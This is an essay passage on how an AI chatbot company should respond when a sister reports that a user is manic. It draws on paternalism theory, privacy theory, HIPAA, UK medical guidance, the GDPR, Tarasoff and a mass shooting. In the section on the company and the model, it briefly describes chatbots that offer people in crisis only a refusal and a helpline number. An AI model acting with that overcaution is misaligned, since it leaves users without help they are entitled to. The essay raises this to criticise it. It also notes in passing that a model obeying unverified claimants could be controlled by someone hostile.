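In *On Liberty*, Mill makes an exception that matters a great deal for Daniel. He imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly. Mania seems to fit that description, but unfortunately falling in love or finishing a novel might fit it too.

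The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out this kind of exception in much more detail. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that soft paternalism protects people from choices of their own that are not voluntary enough, while hard paternalism protects competent adults even from fully voluntary ones. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind, at least as a reason for criminal laws. Coercion, factual mistakes, faulty reasoning, haste or a disturbed emotional state can all make a choice less voluntary. The larger and more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be, so the standard is higher for Daniel selling his flat than for him ordering forty hotel brochures.

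Ruth's request that the chatbot stop praising the plan is the easiest to grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and for that person's good. A chatbot that openly tells Daniel it has doubts about the hotel does not interfere with his liberty, and Mill would call it remonstrating. Covert steering is different because the same definition treats lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. If the chatbot falsely told Daniel that hotels like his were illegal, a follower of Kant would object to the lie even if the outcome were good.

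Suspending the account until Daniel recovers is much harder to defend. Mill would need evidence that Daniel's state stopped him from thinking properly. A soft paternalist could support a short delay, such as holding off on the sale documents for a few days while finding out whether he understands what he is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes soft paternalism as interfering to establish whether the person is acting knowingly and voluntarily, then respecting the answer. An open-ended suspension gives Daniel no chance to show that he is. It would also cut him off from every harmless use of the chatbot, and he could still sell the flat through an estate agent. A hard paternalist could approve the suspension even if Daniel understood everything, but only if it was likely to do him more good than harm, which is doubtful for the same reasons.

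Ruth's request to know what Daniel has been saying conflicts with the instruction he gave in the spring. On Feinberg's view of autonomy, a past voluntary choice can rightfully bind a person now. Daniel was well when he made this one, so telling Ruth would override a voluntary choice, which is hard paternalism. That would be true even if he thanked her later, because, as Arneson points out, later approval does not make the original choice any less voluntary. If Daniel had first given the instruction at four o'clock this morning, a soft paternalist could give it less weight.

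The instruction is also ambiguous, which Daniel probably never considered. "Keep my family out" could mean "tell them nothing", which would allow the provider to read Ruth's letter, or "don't let them influence you", which would rule out acting on it.

Arneson thinks that Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism is too strict. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse even interferences that barely affect a person's control over his life and could do him enormous good. This seems right for extreme cases. If Daniel were about to kill himself and a brief message to Ruth would probably save him, his general wish for privacy would be a poor reason not to send it. A soft paternalist might reach the same conclusion by doubting that the spring instruction was ever meant to cover suicide. Neither argument justifies giving Ruth a transcript about hotels.

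Pope makes a different criticism, that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. A provider's staff could do the same once somebody has called Daniel manic, by describing any choice they disliked as involuntary. Arneson notes that some people's settled character includes a taste for impetuous decisions, and Daniel may always have been someone who would buy a hotel on impulse. Ruth's evidence could help him, because she knows what he is like when he is well and the provider may not. An honest letter might say that he has talked about hotels for ten years and that only the sleeplessness is new.

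### Where the information goes

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the legitimate norms of a setting, rather than as secrecy. She calls this theory contextual integrity. Each norm has five parts: the sender of the information, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. Those terms may include that person's consent, but also confidence, reciprocity or legal requirement.

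Suppose Ruth told Daniel's psychiatrist, in confidence, that he had stopped taking his medication. Most people would think that appropriate even if he had not agreed to it. If she writes to an AI company instead, the sender, subject and type of information stay the same, but the recipient is a business that is not treating him. Ruth also may not know who will read the letter or how long the company will keep it. It also matters whether she learned what she reports by hearing him pace the floor all night or by copying messages off his phone.

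A new flow of information can be justified on this theory. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms, then compares the old and new practices by the interests of everyone affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Ruth's letter does reasonably well on interests, as long as the company uses it only to decide how to treat Daniel. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that use should be a sixth part of the theory, partly because company takeovers can transfer data to new owners. Character.AI's adult chat histories are about to move to a buyer, and a sister's letter attached to such an account might go with them.

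The comparison with a hospital is less helpful here because people broadly agree on what a hospital is for, while Daniel uses the same chatbot as a business adviser, a diary and company at night. Letters from relatives fit badly if the chatbot is mainly a confidant, but they may help if it is mainly an adviser, since an adviser needs accurate facts.

Sending Daniel's words to Ruth is easier to judge, because he said them in private and had asked for her to be excluded. Nissenbaum argues that patients who expect their information to reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of medicine. A chatbot that passed confidences to relatives would risk the same result, whether people used it as an adviser or a diary. But Nissenbaum accepts that a setting's purposes can sometimes override a patient's preference, as when doctors report an infectious disease, so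 her theory could allow a warning in an emergency.

### What falls to the company and what to the model

Someone still has to act on Ruth's letter. Philosophers disagree about whether the model itself can owe duties. It is easier to settle who is responsible in practice, because the company trains the model and answers for how it behaves. The company can divide the work between its staff and the model, but it remains responsible for what both do.

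Staff have to handle Ruth's letter. They can check who she is, compare her account with what the provider already knows, write back to her and reconsider a decision next week. A model in the middle of a conversation can do little of this, and if it obeyed anyone who claimed to be a worried sister, someone who wanted to harm Daniel could control it. But staff may not reach the letter until Thursday, and Daniel is talking to the model tonight, so the model needs to respond sensibly to what he himself reveals, including how little he has slept. If it explains its caution by pointing to his own words, it can be open with him without exposing Ruth.

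*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should owe its user a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's to a client. The AI would disclose private information to third parties only with the user's explicit permission or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation. A model loyal to Daniel could still use Ruth's evidence, since a loyal lawyer would want to know that a client selling his home was ill. But the model should use her evidence for his benefit rather than hers. Someone else then has to look after Ruth's interests, and the company is better placed to do that than a model that is supposed to be on Daniel's side. Even a loyal model should refuse to help Daniel threaten her.

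A company could also take Ruth's letter mainly as a warning about lawsuits, and make the model refuse to discuss anything sensitive with Daniel. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that chatbots that offer people in crisis only a refusal and a helpline number may harm those with nobody else to turn to. They want a chatbot to ask directly about risk, stay supportive and help the person find a realistic next step. They present an argument, not trial results, and several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot. But they are surely right that a sister who asks for help does not want her brother to lose the only listener he has left.

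Even if the company decides to take no action on Daniel's account, a person should reply to Ruth, advise her on what to do if he gets worse, and give her a way to write again.

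## Medical confidentiality and data protection: listening, telling and keeping records

Doctors have long taken calls from worried relatives. Suppose that Ruth also rings Daniel's psychiatrist, and that in the spring Daniel told the psychiatrist, as he had told the chatbot, to keep his family out of his affairs. The psychiatrist can tell Ruth very little but can listen to everything she has to say, because medical confidentiality restricts what clinicians may tell families but hardly restricts listening to them.

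### Listening

In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose Privacy Rule covers health insurers and most clinicians and hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, HIPAA "in no way prevents" clinicians from listening to worried relatives and using what they learn in the patient's care. Clinicians may do this even if the patient has forbidden them to tell the family anything.

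The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, goes further than this permission. Its *Confidentiality*, in force since 2017, tells doctors that they should not refuse to hear a relative's concerns on the grounds of confidentiality. The GMC told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it had clarified the point after hearing that some doctors were reluctant to listen for that reason.

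The GMC adds that doctors should consider whether the patient would see listening as a breach of trust, especially if the patient has asked them not to listen to certain people. If Daniel had described Ruth as a bully who rings his doctors whenever he disobeys her, the psychiatrist would have a good reason to keep the call short. A general wish for privacy would be a weaker reason to ignore the news that he has stopped his medication.

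A clinician can also disclose confidential information while listening. The GMC warns doctors against confirming or denying what a relative believes about the patient's health. If Ruth says, "He's off his lithium again, isn't he?", a sympathetic "I'm worried too" would suggest that she is right. The psychiatrist can instead ask when she last saw Daniel sleep, and explain that she can give information about him but can't receive any. A provider's staff could likewise thank Ruth and ask her questions without confirming that Daniel has an account.

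There is limited evidence that information from relatives improves care. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, which studies suicides among psychiatric patients, recommends that services work more closely with families. But clinicians who look back after a death know the outcome, and may overestimate how much a phone call would have changed it. Randomised trials give firmer evidence that family therapy reduces relapse in schizophrenia. However, this therapy usually involves months of meetings, often with the patient in the room, so the trials don't measure the effect of a single letter from a relative, let alone one sent to an AI company.

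### Telling

Section 164.510(b) of the US regulations (eCFR) sets out when a clinician may speak to a patient's family. When the patient is available and able to decide, the clinician may share information with a relative involved in the patient's care if the patient agrees, if the patient has a chance to object and doesn't, or if the clinician reasonably infers that the patient doesn't object. The clinician may share only what is directly relevant to the relative's part in that care. HHS gives the example of a psychiatrist who discusses a patient's drugs with the sister who came to the appointment. But a nurse may not discuss a patient's condition with the patient's brother after the patient has said she doesn't want her family to know about it.

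If incapacity or an emergency prevents the patient from deciding, the clinician may share information when that is in the patient's best interests. HHS says this can apply during temporary psychosis as well as unconsciousness. The clinician should still consider the patient's earlier wishes, and should offer the choice again once the patient recovers. Daniel's instruction from the spring would therefore count against telling Ruth in October, even if he could no longer decide for himself, though it might not be decisive.

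If Daniel can still make his own decisions and objects, an American psychiatrist may tell Ruth about his condition only to avert a serious and imminent threat to his or someone else's health or safety, and only if she is in a position to help. For example, HHS says a doctor may warn the family when a patient stops taking his medication if the doctor knows from experience that this patient is at high risk of suicide when the medication falls below an effective level. A plan to buy a hotel alone would not be enough, because it mainly threatens Daniel's money. HIPAA permits these disclosures but does not require them, and state law may be stricter.

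British doctors have less freedom to disclose information when a patient endangers only himself. Under the GMC's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, if a patient with capacity refuses disclosure, a doctor should usually respect that, even if it leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of death. The GMC makes a very narrow exception for preventing a serious crime against the patient, and calls this an uncertain area of law. So if Daniel were suicidal but still had capacity, an American psychiatrist could ring Ruth, while a British one would normally need his permission. If other people face death or serious harm, a British doctor may disclose information without consent when the benefit outweighs both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality.

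### Whether the patient can read what a relative said

American patients generally have a right to see their medical records, so Ruth may worry that Daniel will one day read her account of him. Section 164.524 lets a clinician withhold information that someone other than a health care provider gave under a promise of confidentiality, if showing it to the patient would probably reveal who gave it. The patient has no right to have that refusal reviewed. HHS says this exception lets families pass on safety information without fear of damaging their relationship with the patient.

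Ruth should therefore ask for the promise before she starts talking. The exception protects her identity more than the information she gives. The psychiatrist might have to release a note that Daniel had been shouting in the street, because any of his neighbours could have reported it, but the exception could cover a note about what he said at Ruth's kitchen table, which could only have come from her. Without a promise, the psychiatrist could still withhold a passage about Ruth after judging that its release would probably cause her substantial harm, but Daniel could have that decision reviewed.

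In the UK, the General Medical Council tells doctors to make clear to relatives that the doctor might need to tell the patient what they have said, for example if it has influenced the treatment. Patients also have a right under data protection law to see the information held about them. A doctor can withhold information that would be likely to cause serious harm to someone's health, and does not have to identify a relative as the source unless the relative agrees or it is reasonable to do so without their agreement.

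An American psychiatrist can thus promise Ruth more than a British one. The British warning may put some relatives off, but it is more realistic, because if the psychiatrist suddenly asks Daniel about lithium and hotels, he will probably guess who rang, even if he can't find it in his file.

### A clinician who wants to write to an AI company

Suppose the psychiatrist now wants to write to the provider and ask it to stop the chatbot from praising the hotel plan. Even without a diagnosis, the letter would disclose health information, because it would show that Daniel has a psychiatrist.

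The simplest solution is for Daniel to give permission. HIPAA calls this an authorization, and section 164.508 requires it to describe the information, name who may send and receive it, state the purpose and an expiry date or event, and be signed and dated. In the spring, Daniel could have signed a form that let his psychiatrist tell one named company about any manic episode in the following year, so that its chatbot would be more cautious with him. He could withdraw permission in writing at any time, which is a problem because he might do so in October, while manic. The form would also have to warn him that the company could pass the information on and that HIPAA might no longer protect it. Daniel would need none of this paperwork if he wrote to the company himself, perhaps with his psychiatrist's help.

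Without permission, the psychiatrist would probably have to rely on the exception for serious threats. Section 164.512(j), also in the eCFR, allows a disclosure that the clinician believes in good faith is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen that threat, and the disclosure must be consistent with other law and professional ethics. The rule presumes good faith if the clinician relies on a credible account from someone who appears to know the facts, so a psychiatrist who has not seen Daniel for a month could rely partly on Ruth. In *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, HHS promises not to second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that such a threat exists.

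It is much less clear whether a chatbot company is "reasonably able" to lessen a threat. HHS mentions relatives, friends, caregivers, the police and school staff, all of whom could speak to the patient or go to them. Its examples do not include technology companies, but its wording covers anyone in a position to help, and sometimes a company would be. If a patient was using a chatbot to plan an attack on his former wife, or believed it was telling him to jump from a roof that night, the company might be able to stop the replies within minutes, which no relative could do from outside the account.

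On the other hand, the company can help only if someone reads the message in time. OpenAI took about a day to answer Jane Doe, and her former boyfriend apparently kept his access for months. A patient can also open another chatbot. The disclosure must also be necessary, which is harder to argue if a crisis team is already on its way. The exception therefore seems to cover only emergencies in which the conversation itself is part of the danger, and then only in addition to calling the emergency services. The hotel plan would almost certainly not qualify. A provider could make the exception easier to use by publishing an urgent contact route with trained staff, because clinicians would then have more reason to believe that a message would help.

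Even in an emergency, the psychiatrist should send only what the company needs, which might be the account's email address and one sentence about the danger. HHS says that HIPAA does not require the clinician to tell the patient at the time of the disclosure, though the patient privacy notice should include an example of this kind of disclosure. State law largely determines whether a clinician is required, rather than just allowed, to warn somebody. The best-known decision on this is the California case Tarasoff.

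A British psychiatrist would normally need Daniel's explicit consent to share information with an AI company, because the company is not part of the team treating him. If he refused and other people were at risk, the psychiatrist would have to apply the GMC's public-interest test, weighing the danger against the damage to Daniel's future engagement with treatment and to trust in doctors generally. An Ontario study of doctors' warnings about unfit drivers helps to gauge the damage to engagement. The psychiatrist should also consider whether something less intrusive would work, tell Daniel beforehand if that is safe and practicable, and record the reasons.

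Clinicians have more freedom to report a fault in the product. HIPAA does not cover information that cannot reasonably identify a patient, so a psychiatrist could tell a company that its chatbot had advised several people to stop taking lithium. This would not help Daniel tonight, but it might help other users. HIPAA also lets clinicians identify a patient without permission when they report harm from a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the company responsible for it. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device under FDA rules, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, but companies do not usually offer general-purpose chatbots for diagnosis or treatment. A psychiatrist may therefore find it easier to report harm from a regulated depression app than from a general-purpose chatbot.

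### HIPAA after the report arrives

HIPAA binds health insurers, most clinicians and hospitals, and the "business associates" that handle health information for them. It does not bind others who receive that information. The FTC says the rules likely do not apply to information in an ordinary consumer app, even if it originally came from a doctor. HHS's *Does a HIPAA Covered Entity bear Liability* describes the same result when a patient has a hospital send records to an app the patient chose. A psychiatrist's report would usually lose its HIPAA protection too once a chatbot company received it. HIPAA would never have protected Ruth's letter, because it does not apply to what a patient's sister discloses.

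Companies that work for a health organisation are an exception. MedCity News (2026) reports that health organisations that buy business versions of OpenAI's or Anthropic's tools can negotiate a business associate agreement, which makes the AI company share legal responsibility for protecting patients' information. Such an agreement covers the company's work for the organisation, so if Daniel's psychiatrist used an AI tool at work under one, that would not normally bring Daniel's personal account, or a report about it, under HIPAA.

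Users who upload their own records are in a similar position. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that health information given to ChatGPT lacks the protections it would have with a doctor, although OpenAI says it keeps this information separate from other chats and does not train its models on it.

The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that assured Ruth her letter was confidential and then shared it with advertisers would be taking a serious legal risk. HIPAA gives Daniel a right to see his psychiatrist's file, but not to see what an AI company has been told about him. For that he would have to look to state law, and only some states, including California, give consumers a right of access.

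### Storing a report under the GDPR

Daniel would have far more rights if he lived in Dublin. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects personal data whatever kind of organisation holds it. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Ruth's letter would contain personal data about Daniel, so the provider would need a legal ground to keep it.

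A company can use most personal data on the basis of its legitimate interests, if the person's own interests do not outweigh them. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a listed exception applies, and a letter about mania and missed medication plainly contains health data. Leaving out the word "bipolar" might not help, since the EU's highest court has interpreted the category broadly.

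The exception for vital interests, which sounds the most suitable, is very narrow. It allows health data to be used when this is necessary to protect someone's life, or something close to it, and the person the data describes is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious man would meet the incapacity condition, but Daniel, who is awake and negotiating with estate agents, probably would not unless his illness had taken away his capacity. The condition applies even when the life at risk is somebody else's. If a user were threatening his former wife and could consent but would refuse, this exception would not let the provider store a psychiatrist's report about his delusions.

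The exception for health care does not fit well either, because it depends on professionals with a duty of secrecy, and the company is not treating Daniel. A provider might argue that users consent implicitly by accepting its terms, but Article 9 requires explicit consent. The GMC warns doctors that implied consent is not enough for health data under the GDPR, and a chatbot company can hardly claim more freedom than a doctor.

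National law may fill part of the gap, since Article 9 lets countries allow some uses of data that serve a substantial public interest. The UK has a safeguarding provision for adults who need care or support and, because of those needs, cannot protect themselves from harm. It sometimes lets an organisation use such a person's data without consent, if asking for consent would undermine the protection. This might cover Daniel at his most unwell. But a company operating in thirty European countries would have to check each one's law and might reasonably decide that deleting the letter was safer.

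The most reliable legal ground for storing such reports is the user's explicit consent, given in advance. While setting up his account, Daniel could agree that the provider may store and use reports from Ruth and his psychiatrist about his bipolar disorder. But he could withdraw that consent later, and the provider would still have no clear ground for storing reports about users who had never thought about whether to consent. So the GDPR makes it easier to accept reports from people the user has chosen than from strangers, although a stranger may be the one in danger.

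Most of Doe's report described harassment, for which a company could more easily have relied on legitimate interests, but her remarks about her former boyfriend's "reality-distorting beliefs" might have counted as health data. The GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offences. A form that asked threatened people what the user did, without inviting a diagnosis, would collect less of the most restricted information.

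### Telling Daniel about the letter

A company that gets personal data from somebody else must normally tell the person the data describes. Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to explain who it is, what it is doing with the data and what kinds of data it holds. *What information you must supply under the GDPR*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also lists the source of the data and says that the company must provide the information within a reasonable period. The GDPR caps that period at one month. If the company uses the data to contact the person, it must explain by the first contact. A provider that wrote to Daniel because of Ruth's letter therefore could not present its message as a routine check-in.

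Thomas Helbing's *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, a lawyer's guide, lists four exceptions to this duty. The company need not tell people what they already know. It is also exempt if telling them would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of using the data, if the law expressly provides for obtaining the data, or if professional secrecy applies. The exception for impairing the purpose is the most useful here. If telling Daniel tonight might make him harm himself, the company could justify waiting. It would be much harder to justify never telling him on the grounds that he would be annoyed with Ruth.

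Daniel could also ask for a copy of his data under Article 15, and for any available information about its source. But giving him a copy must not harm the rights of others. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* explains that the company does not always have to provide the whole document and may have to anonymise the parts about other people. The letter also contains Ruth's personal data, so she has an interest in what the company releases.

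If Ruth had got something wrong, Daniel could ask the company to correct it, and could require it to limit its use of the disputed information while it checked. Some errors, such as the wrong date for his last admission, are easy to fix. Where he and Ruth disagree and the company can't establish who is right, it can record "Daniel's sister reported that he had stopped his medication" instead of "Daniel has stopped his medication", and add his denial. This is fairer to him and describes what the company knows more accurately. He could also ask the company to erase the letter, and would have a strong case if the company had no valid ground for keeping it.

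### What a company can promise a relative

These rights make it risky for a provider to promise Ruth complete secrecy. In Europe it may have to tell Daniel that it holds a report about him, and may have to reveal the source. Removing her name would do little to hide her identity if the letter described an argument in her kitchen. In the US a company could promise more, because HIPAA's right of access does not bind it, but a court could still order it to hand over the letter in a lawsuit.

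Secrecy also puts Daniel at a disadvantage. If the provider restricts his account because of a letter he can't see, he can't point out that Ruth wrote it the day after he refused to lend her money. Even a short summary would let him answer the main claims. But being identified as the source could be dangerous for someone like Doe, so a provider would have much stronger grounds for withholding her name than Ruth's.

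The GMC's approach would suit a provider better than a blanket promise. Before Ruth submits anything, the company should tell her on the form that it will not volunteer her name, that Daniel may have a legal right to learn about the report, and that he may guess who sent it. It should also ask whether she would be in danger if he found out. Some relatives will then decide not to write, but those who do will know the risks.

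## The duty to protect people at risk from a patient or user

HIPAA allows an American psychiatrist to warn people about a dangerous patient. Many states impose a duty to protect, which grew out of a 1969 murder in California. Families of people killed by a ChatGPT user now want courts to hold OpenAI responsible for failing to alert anyone.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. According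 to her parents, no one warned the family. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her soon after her return.

Her parents sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California revived the part about the failure to warn. People generally have no legal duty to control what somebody else does, or to warn those whom that person endangers. An exception applies to defendants who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that treating a patient was enough. Earlier courts had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease that the doctor had negligently failed to diagnose in a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone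 must therefore take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

The police had heard from a psychologist that Poddar was dangerous, had him in custody and let him go. The court still ruled that they had no duty to protect Tarasoff, because her parents had not shown a special relationship between the police and Poddar. This part of the ruling gets little attention, but it matters a lot for third-party reports because it means that a credible warning from a clinician does not by itself create a duty to act.

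The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The Supreme Court of California replied that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that Moore had predicted the killing. It also thought that a warning harms a patient far less than confinement does, so some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, accepted a duty for therapists who had actually predicted violence. He objected to extending it to therapists who should have predicted violence but did not, which he said took the profession into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

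California's legislature moved towards Mosk's view in 1985. Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, nobody can sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police is not liable.

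### A father's phone call

The statute refers to what the patient has communicated, which leaves open what happens if the therapist hears about a threat from someone else. The California Court of Appeal addressed that question in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004).

Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer, was seeing a therapist, David Goldstein. In June 2001 he was deeply depressed because his former girlfriend had started a relationship with Keith Ewing. Goldstein knew that Colello had driven past Ewing's house and intercepted his phone messages, but Colello denied planning to do anything. On 21 June Colello told his father that he had lost the desire to live and was considering harming Ewing. His father rang Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a psychiatric hospital that evening. A hospital psychiatrist discharged him the next day, although Goldstein had asked the hospital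 to keep him through the weekend. On 23 June Colello killed Ewing and then himself.

Ewing's parents sued Goldstein for not warning their son or the police. Goldstein argued that the statute protected him because Colello had never told him of any threat. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. California law already treated what close relatives tell a therapist as a confidential communication from the patient, since therapists often need to know about a patient's family and circumstances. Goldstein had also found the father's call credible enough to arrange a hospital bed within hours, so the judges saw no principled reason to ignore it when deciding whether Goldstein should have warned Ewing.

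The judges sent the case back for a trial on what the father had said and whether Goldstein believed it, without finding Goldstein liable. But they agreed that everything else Goldstein knew would not have been enough, so the case could go to a jury only because of the father's call.

This is the closest the law comes to a duty based on a third-party report, though it is quite limited. The relative must report a threat, not just an opinion that the patient is dangerous, and the therapist must actually believe that the patient may seriously injure someone. The ruling covers immediate family who share the information to help the patient's treatment, and the judges expressly left open whether a close friend would qualify. Ruth's letter about lithium and hotels would fall far short of this standard, even if she sent it to Daniel's psychiatrist. So would the report in Doe v. OpenAI, because its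 author was not a relative, was not trying to help with treatment, and had not yet received the explicit threats.

According to *No Duty to Warn in California* (Weinstock, Bonnici and colleagues, 2014), *Ewing* and a companion case also seemed to make therapists automatically liable if they gave no warning and the patient then hurt the victim, whatever else they had done to prevent it. This was a problem when a warning might increase the danger. For example, one hospital patient said that she wanted to kill her father, who was about to leave prison after serving a sentence for killing her mother. He had recently threatened the daughter over her inheritance. Her doctors thought that he was much more likely to kill her than she was to kill him, and that telling him about her threat would increase the risk to her. The legislature changed the law from 2007 and clarified it in 2013. A warning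 still gives a therapist immunity, but a therapist who protects the victim in another way is now liable only if that choice was negligent. The ruling on relatives survived, and the notes to the state's jury instructions still quote it (Justia, *Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*).

An AI company could make the same mistake those doctors nearly had to make. If an abusive husband reported his wife's angry messages about him, the company could put her in danger by telling him what she had typed.

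### State rules and the homicide study

The duty varies widely across the United States. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats without requiring it, and four with neither rule. Other counts differ, partly because some courts have said only that they would impose a duty in a suitable case. Therapists rarely lose these cases on appeal. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases over about two decades, six of which were verdicts for the plaintiff, though this count leaves out settlements and cases that nobody appealed.

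It is less clear whether the duty saves lives. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this by classifying each state's law and comparing homicide rates before and after states adopted one. His doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), used data from 1981 to 2003 and a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between states, such as one state always having more murders than its neighbours. He concluded that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. The published version, Edwards (2014), gives the increase as 0.4 in the homicide rate, which is normally counted per 100,000 people.

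Edwards's explanation is that the duty drives dangerous people away from help. Patients who know about it may hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists may avoid risky patients. In two surveys he cites, 25% and 60% of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to talk. He points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate this, since the law exposed them to lawsuits.

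It would be a mistake to put much weight on the 5%.

 

States did not adopt these laws at random. American homicide rates rose in the 1980s and fell in the 1990s, at different times in different places, and a fixed-effects model does not automatically control for such changes. The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the UK. If the American share were similar, and the laws affected only that group, homicides by people in the group would have had to rise by half. The group might be larger if the laws put people off seeking help, but the study did not observe patients leaving therapy. Edwards reports that his results held up under falsification tests and several versions of the model, so the study is still a reason not to assume that a duty to warn makes people safer.

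Even if Edwards is right, his explanation applies less to outside reports, because it depends on patients fearing that a therapist will pass on what they say. If the trigger is something a man told his father, he has less reason to hide it from his therapist, though he may become more careful around his father.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, which contained scenarios involving gun violence, and banned it. They also considered telling the police. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Some members of the safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is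 Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). After the authorities released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

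Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, which came eight months after the ban. Officers might have visited her, found her calm and left, as the Berkeley police did with Poddar. But a referral would have given people who could meet her a chance to judge the danger, while the ban only removed an account she could replace.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer the case, and under the new rules it would have referred the June account. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users to local help, get better at detecting banned users who return, and keep strengthening its criteria with the government's advice.

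The letter does not mention reports from parents, teachers or doctors, although one might have helped most with the second account. OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found this user only once it had her name. Someone who knew her could have supplied the name months earlier, though this assumes that someone around her was worried enough about her use of ChatGPT to write to the company.

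### Extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should consider a duty to protect for AI companies. In her view, *Tarasoff* rests on the defendant's special knowledge of a danger posed by someone for whom the defendant has a particular responsibility, and an AI company may be in that position with a user. A warning from an AI company would usually break a weaker promise of confidentiality than a warning from a therapist. The duty would also let courts ask whether the company behaved reasonably without first deciding whether a chatbot is legally a product. She proposes starting with only the conversations that a company's automated systems have already flagged.

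The point about confidentiality is the weakest part of Lior's argument. Many people tell chatbots things they hide from their families and doctors, and poor legal protection for those secrets is an odd reason to disclose more of them. The rest is stronger, and Lior herself sets out most of the objections to it.

Moderators are even less qualified than therapists to predict violence, and the problem is much worse when a company scans everyone, because violence is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 will seriously attack someone this year, and that a screening process catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 1,000. Among 900 million users, it would flag about 8,100 dangerous people and 900,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If outsiders instead reported 10,000 users, of whom one in 100 was dangerous, the same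 process would flag 90 dangerous people and about ten harmless ones.

Real reports would not improve the odds this much. Many harmless people who get reported will be angry or unwell, and their chats may look alarming too. Some people who send reports will lie. But a report can add facts missing from the chats, such as a recent gun purchase or a threat made over dinner. In *Ewing*, one such fact changed the legal result.

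A broad duty to protect might lead a company to search the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people and pass what it found to governments, whereas a therapist has a limited number of patients. An outside report lets the company look at one account for a stated reason, without searching anyone else's. This still intrudes on that user's privacy, and the report could be false, so the company should first ask whether the report describes something serious enough to justify opening the chats.

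Lior also notes that Poddar's victim was identifiable, whereas a user who talks about violence in general may have no particular target. A threatened person who writes to the company identifies herself as the target. She already knows about the danger, so a warning alone would do little for her. She may need the company to restrict the account, preserve the evidence, or tell the police that the user has been asking for her new address. A relative's report is less likely to identify the target, because a mother may know that her son is planning something without knowing whom he wants to hurt.

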